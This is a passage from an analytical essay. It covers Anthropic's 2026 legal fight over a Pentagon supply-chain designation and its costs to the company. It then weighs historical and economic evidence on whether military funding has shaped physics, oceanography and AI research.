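On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without signs of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had failed to give the notice Congress required.

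A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and two former national security advisers, Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan. They argued that the stated security risk was a pretext, since the Pentagon had announced the penalty on social media before beginning any formal process. Vincent reports that they also criticised the Pentagon for never explaining why it needed mass domestic surveillance or how it could conduct it lawfully. No other court can review designations under this law, so the officials expected the decision to govern how the Pentagon treats every defence contractor.

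In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. That is a small sample, and agreeing to rehear a case does not decide it. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request since, so the exclusion remains in force. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was also on hold while the D.C. Circuit decided its case.

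### What the Pentagon lost and gained

The Pentagon gave up the first frontier model on its classified networks, and replacing it took longer than the planned 180 days. That period ended at the beginning of September, but according to Michael, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved on 10 September.

The break was also less complete than Trump's order implied. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and briefed several agencies on it. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. Amodei met senior White House officials that month to discuss working together. Anthropic evidently still had some bargaining power, because it had a capability that the government badly wanted.

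Michael's strongest claim, reported by Vincent, is that relying on a single model was a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so a refusal by any one of them would do less damage. But by July 2025 it already had agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it could have put their models on classified networks without designating Anthropic.

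The designation served as a warning to deter other companies, and Lin described the measures as a public example. CCIA, a trade association of computer and communications companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what might count as a risk. That uncertainty helps the Pentagon in negotiations, because a supplier that doesn't know where the limit is will probably stay well away from it. It may also discourage companies from selling to the military at all.

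### What rivals did

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's statement. In a memo to staff, published by The Information, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. Google signed a classified agreement in April, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers on its classified networks.

Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit. Former judges, retired officers, Catholic theologians and four technology trade associations also filed in its support. The America First Policy Institute filed the only brief for the government. The support for Anthropic did not reduce the number of companies willing to take over its work, and Hegseth had relied on those alternatives when he met Amodei in February.

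### What the refusal cost Anthropic

A customer that stops buying and a government that imposes a legal penalty can do very different amounts of damage. The measures against Anthropic ranged from one to the other:

| Measure | Who had to stop using or buying from Anthropic | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the Pentagon's own purchases | The Pentagon | Lawful, and undisputed |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work on its systems | In force; rehearing requested |
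| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers of national security systems | Ruled unlawful in August |
| Trump's order | Every federal agency | Ruled unlawful for agencies to carry out |
| Hegseth's ban on business dealings | Every company that works with the military | Ruled unlawful; the government did not defend it |

The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, and Anthropic also sold to the military through partners such as Palantir. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon. Anthropic produced these figures to win its case, but the government offered no evidence against them.

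The penalties began to affect Anthropic's civilian business before Lin blocked them. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with questions and doubts. One partner, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing regulator stopped using Claude within days.

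Hegseth's ban on business dealings could have done the most harm. Read literally, it applied to Amazon, which supplies Anthropic with computing power and also works for the Pentagon. Losing computing power could hurt a developer more than losing a customer it can replace, because it needs computers to train and run its models.

The government later cited reports of Anthropic's growth in April and June as proof that the company had not been harmed. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Her reasoning was reasonable for the wider measures, but no court had suspended the designation under the 2018 law. Anthropic grew while that designation was in force, so it could evidently withstand exclusion from military systems.

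Anthropic's stock-market listing supports the same conclusion. The company went public in November 2026, after the D.C. Circuit had upheld the exclusion, and investors bought the shares knowing about the designation. But nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without the dispute, and the listing came after Lin had ruled against the most damaging measures. The listing is therefore good evidence about the cost of losing the Pentagon's business, but not about the cost of a full boycott.

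The 2018 law still allows the ban to be extended to civilian agencies after a review, CGTN (2026) reported. Contractors may also go further than the law requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. For a contractor that earns most of its income from the Pentagon, this may be cheaper than proving that Claude was never used on a military project.

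Anthropic could absorb these losses because most of its customers have nothing to do with the military, and it could pay for two lawsuits at once. It waited four weeks for Lin's first order, long enough for a start-up with a handful of customers, most of them defence contractors, to lose them all.

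## How much of the change did the funding cause?

A frontier developer can survive without the Pentagon's business, as Anthropic did, but it is harder to tell whether military money changed what developers do. That would require knowing what the same people would have built, and how careful they would have been, if the military had never paid them.

A change that followed military funding might have happened without it. Suppose a laboratory takes a military grant in 1965 and demonstrates a robot in 1968. The grant caused the robot only if the laboratory would otherwise have built something else, or built the robot later or less well. Nobody can observe the 1960s without ARPA, so historians and economists look for the closest comparison, such as a country where civilian funders paid for the research or a firm that narrowly missed an award.

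### Forman and Kevles on American physics

Historians first argued over this question about physics. In 1987 Paul Forman published a study of who had paid for American physics between 1940 and 1960, and David Kaiser (2020), a historian at MIT, went through its figures in a lecture. The budget for basic research in physics grew 25-fold in the 15 years from the eve of the Second World War. In 1949, defence-related agencies provided 96 per cent of the money, counting the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body that ran the nuclear weapons complex. By 1954 the share was 98 per cent, although the government had set up the National Science Foundation in 1950 as a civilian alternative.

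Forman thought patronage on this scale had changed physics itself. In Jouvenet's summary of his argument (*L’océan sous surveillance*, 2022), physicists had set out to understand the laws of nature and ended up pursuing technical feats and gadgets. Forman called their belief that they were choosing their own problems "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*).

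Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, agreed that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science between 1945 and 1957. But he thought physics had flourished under them and become more varied. Particle physics did well, and so did fields closer to weapons, such as microelectronics. Kevles also objected to the idea that this funding had distorted physics, because there is no undistorted physics to compare it with. Earlier physicists had depended on universities, foundations and companies, which had preferences of their own.

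This objection works well against the claim that funding "distorted" physics, but less well against the claim that funding "changed" it, because a historian can show that physicists moved from one set of problems to another without deciding which set was the true physics.

Wang's own case, a particle accelerator two miles long, partly supports both men. Stanford physicists asked three agencies to fund it in 1957, estimating that construction would cost $78 million. Their proposal justified the machine almost entirely by its value to physics. Privately they hoped the Office of Naval Research would pay, because it tended to leave universities more freedom than the Atomic Energy Commission, which scientists criticised for micromanagement and red tape. So the physicists kept control of the research question, as Kevles would expect, and considered a military patron less intrusive than a nominally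 civilian one. But the Cold War helped determine which physicists' question received so much money, since President Eisenhower backed the machine in 1959 to demonstrate American strength in science after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite.

Later research weakened the contrast between building gadgets and doing real science. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) looks at quantum electronics and quantum optics, which supporters of the distortion argument had used as main examples. Physicists who worked on military devices in those fields were also studying the foundations of their subject. The essay follows one of them, Marlan Scully, whose applied and basic work each contributed to the other. His career may not be typical of the profession, but it shows that a military project doesn't have to crowd out deeper questions.

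According to Physics Today, the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in matter, grew out of the hope in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. If he is right, military money changed the content of physics a good deal without making it shallower.

### What oceanographers did not study

A patron's influence is easier to see in the research that scientists didn't do. Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, looked for this influence in her history of American oceanography, *Science on a Mission* (2021). The Office of Naval Research was the field's only patron for several decades, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Navy needed to know how sound travels under water, which depends on temperature and salinity, so oceanographers learned a great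 deal about both.

Oceanographers learned much less about marine life. Jouvenet recounts that in 1965 an oceanographer proposed using *Alvin*, the Navy's deep-diving submersible, to look for a giant squid in the wild. The Navy refused, and the first such observation, by a Japanese team, did not make news until 2005. Oreskes also concluded that oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. Some wanted to, but the military's priorities prevented it.

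Rejected proposals partly answer Kevles. They show what researchers would have done with a more sympathetic funder, even if no one can define undistorted science. The record is imperfect, since a civilian agency might also have rejected the squid proposal.

Oreskes's book also casts doubt on what scientists remember. Oceanographers used to joke that they painted their projects blue, pretending their research had naval uses to get the Navy's money. According to Watkins and Ohnesorge's review, also titled *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes found that scientists instead "painted their projects white", describing work that the Navy had shaped as if curiosity alone had motivated it. Popular histories of *Alvin* play down the Navy's part in its development. But the Navy wanted it for rescue and salvage, and scientists could not use it for basic research until it had completed three years of strategic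 missions.

Oreskes suggests several reasons, including self-deception and a wish to seem trustworthy. Many oceanographers were also sincerely anti-communist, so the Navy's priorities seemed like common sense to them. People who share their patron's assumptions feel little pressure from the patron. John McCarthy's statement that ARPA never tried to influence his laboratory's work is therefore good evidence that nobody gave him orders, but it does little to show that the money had no effect on what he thought was worth doing.

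A funder that never asks about side effects can leave a field unable to answer questions about them decades later, as military funding did in oceanography. After the Cold War, when that funding fell sharply, some oceanographers proposed to measure the warming of the oceans by sending loud sound pulses across them. They were surprised when marine biologists and the public objected that the sound might harm whales and other sea mammals. The oceanographers had few professional ties to the biologists and could not produce convincing evidence that the sound was harmless.

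### Did ARPA change what AI became?

In *The Closed World* (1996), Paul Edwards argued that the military deeply influenced AI. In his view, the field under ARPA joined an impossible effort to enclose the United States in an "impenetrable bubble of high technology", and concern with command and control also shaped Licklider's plans for interactive computing. On this account, ARPA did not need to give orders, because its officials and researchers already saw the world as something a computer could monitor and help control.

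Arthur Norberg, who had interviewed Licklider, and Judy O'Neill gave a friendlier account in *Transforming Computer Technology* (1996), a history of IPTO that began as a project for DARPA. They emphasised that the office was run by directors who came from the research community, knew the subject and looked for work that would serve both computing and defence. If they are right, researchers influenced the Pentagon through the people it hired. Widder and colleagues later found a similar pattern, with researchers and funders setting each other's agendas.

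Thomas Haigh takes a third position in Communications of the ACM. He sees the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. He quotes Philip Agre, who wrote that if AI was the military's servant, it had "a wildly indulgent master". Agre did his graduate work at MIT on military funding.

The early record supports Haigh on the field's goals and Edwards on its means. AI's founders wanted to build thinking machines before ARPA existed, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where they first met as a group. But Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote their theorem-proving program while working at RAND, a research organisation set up to support the Air Force. RAND supplied one of the country's first modern computers and a programmer, Clifford Shaw, who made the program fit in the computer's tiny memory. Without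 the military, they would probably have had the same goal but taken much longer to reach it.

Haigh also found that interest in AI kept growing after DARPA became more demanding. The AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Joining a group is cheap, so these figures are weak evidence of how much research its members could afford. But the growth makes it hard to believe that the field would have collapsed without generous military contracts.

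Those contracts had a more lasting effect on who led the field. The main international AI conference in 1977 drew nearly 1,000 registrants, and six of its nine invited papers came from Simon, Marvin Minsky, McCarthy and people trained by Simon or his student Edward Feigenbaum. ARPA had chosen to fund these leaders' laboratories in the 1960s, and a newcomer in 1977 would have learned from these leaders what counted as a good problem.

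There is less evidence on whether a civilian patron would have made the founders more careful. Molecular biologists, who relied mostly on civilian money, asked their colleagues in 1974 to suspend some gene-splicing experiments until they understood the dangers, but they had a specific accident in mind, the escape of an altered microbe. AI programs of the time struggled to stack toy blocks, and that weakness probably explains the lack of similar caution in AI better than the source of the money does.

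### Britain, Japan and China

The Science Research Council, a civilian body, was an important source of money for AI in Britain. In the early 1970s it asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. Haigh writes that the council wanted grounds to stop funding Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important in the country. In his 1973 report, Lighthill endorsed practical work on industrial automation and research on how the brain works. He opposed the more ambitious attempt to combine the two in a general science of machine intelligence, and British support for AI shrank. Haigh doubts that an attack on one controversial laboratory could have caused the international decline that people often blame on it.

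In Britain, a civilian patron lost patience at about the same time as ARPA did and also preferred practical work. Military funding therefore cannot be the only reason American AI turned towards applications. Whether the patron was military or civilian seems to have mattered more for which applications were chosen. Lighthill's report favoured factories, while DARPA went on to fund scout vehicles and help for fighter pilots.

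A comparison with Japan comes closer to a direct test. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge using many processors at once. The planners also hoped for machines that could understand speech and translate between languages. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme the next year to develop much of the same technology. Two governments with different purposes chose similar research goals, which suggests that the goals came largely from what computer scientists then believed was feasible.

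The two programmes were not independent, though. Japanese planners drew on American AI research, much of which ARPA had paid for, and DARPA used the Japanese project to argue for its own budget. The programmes also had different technical goals. DARPA wanted a program that could recognise a pilot's commands over the noise of a fighter aircraft, which a trade ministry has no reason to require.

An army can use a model it did not pay to develop. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, grew out of a hedge fund and lets anyone download its models' weights. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year had referred to DeepSeek. The Pentagon put Tencent, another Chinese developer, on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and Tencent denied that it belonged there. A tender that names a model is evidence of what the military wants to buy,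 but it does not show that military money influenced how the developer trained the model.

China is a poor guide to how AI would develop without military influence, because its government has many ways to direct companies other than defence contracts. Since 2023, its rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and developers have therefore trained their models to avoid some political subjects.

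### What economists have measured

Economists have better tools for separating cause from coincidence, although they have used them to study output. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) asked how an increase in government spending affects private research. Public money might "crowd out" private money if companies let the state pay for projects they would have funded anyway, or "crowd in" private money if the public projects make further research worthwhile.

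Governments may support industries that are already booming, or ones in trouble, so a simple comparison would mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore used predicted changes in defence research spending, because military budgets rise and fall largely for reasons, such as wars and elections, that have little to do with how promising an industry's research looks. They applied the method to industries across the rich countries of the OECD and to individual firms in France.

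They found that 10 per cent more government research money led, on average, to 5 to 6 per cent more private research spending, an effect called crowding in. For example, if the government spends $1 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million from the government would lead the companies to spend $200 million to $240 million more. They also found that the extra private research raised productivity.

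Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. Researchers in Britain and Japan could build on work that the Pentagon had funded, so comparing America with those countries will understate the effect of the Pentagon's money.

The estimate is an average over many industries, and frontier AI is unusual because companies already spend so much on it that a Pentagon prototype contract is tiny by comparison. The study therefore isn't evidence that such a contract causes a large increase in private spending.

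A second study compares open-ended and directed funding. From 2018, in a programme for small businesses, the Air Force ran conventional competitions, in which it specified the product it wanted, alongside open ones, in which firms suggested their own ideas. In an early draft, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2022) used records from 2003 to 2019 to compare firms that scored just above the cut-off in a competition with firms that scored just below it. If the cut-off is 70, a firm with 71 and a firm with 69 are probably about equally good, so a later difference between them is likely to come from the award.

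The published version of *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found that open awards led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they increased "lock-in" by making firms more dependent on the programme itself. Openness attracted different firms, but Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) report evidence that it also had an effect apart from this.

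This evidence fits Licklider's approach and counts against the view that the military gets more for its money by specifying the product in advance. The evidence comes from small firms, however, and a developer with billions of dollars in revenue may respond differently.

The two studies measure outcomes such as private spending, productivity and the military's use of new technology, but neither measures safety. A firm that dropped half its tests to finish a prototype sooner would count as a success in both, provided the product sold. To learn about caution, economists would need records from before and after an award showing what firms tested, which projects they stopped and who objected. They would also need data from many firms, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

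### Competition, China, politics and conviction

Without such data, the effect of military money on frontier developers has to be judged against the other things that changed at the same time, most obviously commercial competition. Bowne wrote in early 2023, more than two years before the Pentagon's prototype agreements for frontier models, that commercial industry was paying for most AI development, with civilian uses in mind. Competition for those customers can explain why developers release models quickly and publish less about them. It also explains why companies with enormous costs looked for new buyers. But a commercial customer such as a bank has no reason to care whether its supplier forbids military use, so developers would have dropped that rule only if they had a military customer, or at least the prospect of one.

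Rivalry with China is harder to separate from the funding because it may have caused both the funding and the change. If fear of China led the Pentagon to buy more AI and also persuaded executives that defence work was right, contracts and looser rules would appear together even if neither had caused the other. Executives could also cite China because it sounds better than revenue. One test of whether they mean it is whether they have made decisions that cost their companies money. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is at least as much as the Pentagon was offering per year, so Anthropic's concern about China looks genuine.

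Donald Trump's return to office explains some of the changes, but others came before it. OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses and Anthropic made its first exceptions for government customers in the first half of 2024, while Joe Biden was president. Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, two weeks after Trump took office. Politics had a clearer effect on the government's terms for using the models. In October 2024 the Biden administration told national security agencies to adopt frontier models faster, but it also issued a list of forbidden uses. Fifteen months later the Pentagon was asking suppliers to permit any lawful use. The customer and the kind of budget were the same, so the difference in terms came from the people in charge.

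Leaders' own convictions mattered too. In June and July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling, and in 2026 the Pentagon wanted the same broad permission from all of them. Three agreed to some version of it and Anthropic did not. The offers were so similar that money cannot explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Google decided after it had seen the government penalise Anthropic. The case of the oceanographers Oreskes studied also suggests that convictions are not wholly separate from funding, since people often come to believe in work that pays them.

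Some changes have no plausible cause other than a government customer. Anthropic would hardly have trained versions of Claude that refuse fewer national security requests if no security agency had wanted them, and OpenAI would not have needed engineers with clearances to help run its models on classified networks. These changes affect particular products and teams. There is much weaker evidence that military demand has redirected the research behind the general models, which developers would want to make better at programming and reasoning anyway.

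### Why influence can exceed the sum paid

The contracts are small compared with the companies' other business. A ceiling of $200 million over two years allows an average of $100 million a year. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its annual revenue rate had passed $20 billion, and in February Anthropic reported a rate of $14 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in more than $400 billion in 2025.

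| Company | Annual revenue, around the start of 2026 | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $14 billion | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | Over $20 billion | Under 0.5% |
| Alphabet | Over $400 billion | Under 0.03% |

Anthropic has grown since then, so its share would now be even smaller. By March 2026, the Pentagon had recorded about $2 million for OpenAI, roughly what the company earned in an hour. Any influence the Pentagon has over frontier developers therefore cannot come from the kind of financial dependence that McCarthy's laboratory had on ARPA.

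The first contract may matter mainly because it could lead to larger ones. If a manager thinks a prototype has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a $5 billion programme, that chance is worth $500 million on average, more than the first contract's ceiling. The Pentagon also influences what its contractors buy, which is partly why Anthropic estimated the cost of the government's penalties at many times the value of its own agreement.

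Military funding that is trivial to a company can also be vital to one of its divisions. The staff who sell to governments have sales targets to meet, and they relay the customer's complaints to the engineers. No equivalent team is paid to represent the people a military system might harm.

The influence of funding also depends on how much money a developer would lose by doing what the funder wants. Redirecting its main research towards military problems would take scarce computers and staff away from products that earn far more, and $100 million a year would not make up for that. Rewriting a usage policy, however, costs almost nothing. A ban on military use brings in no revenue, and the people who value it most are usually employees and outside critics. If nobody with power in the company is willing to defend the ban, a small contract, or just the hope of one, can be enough to remove it.
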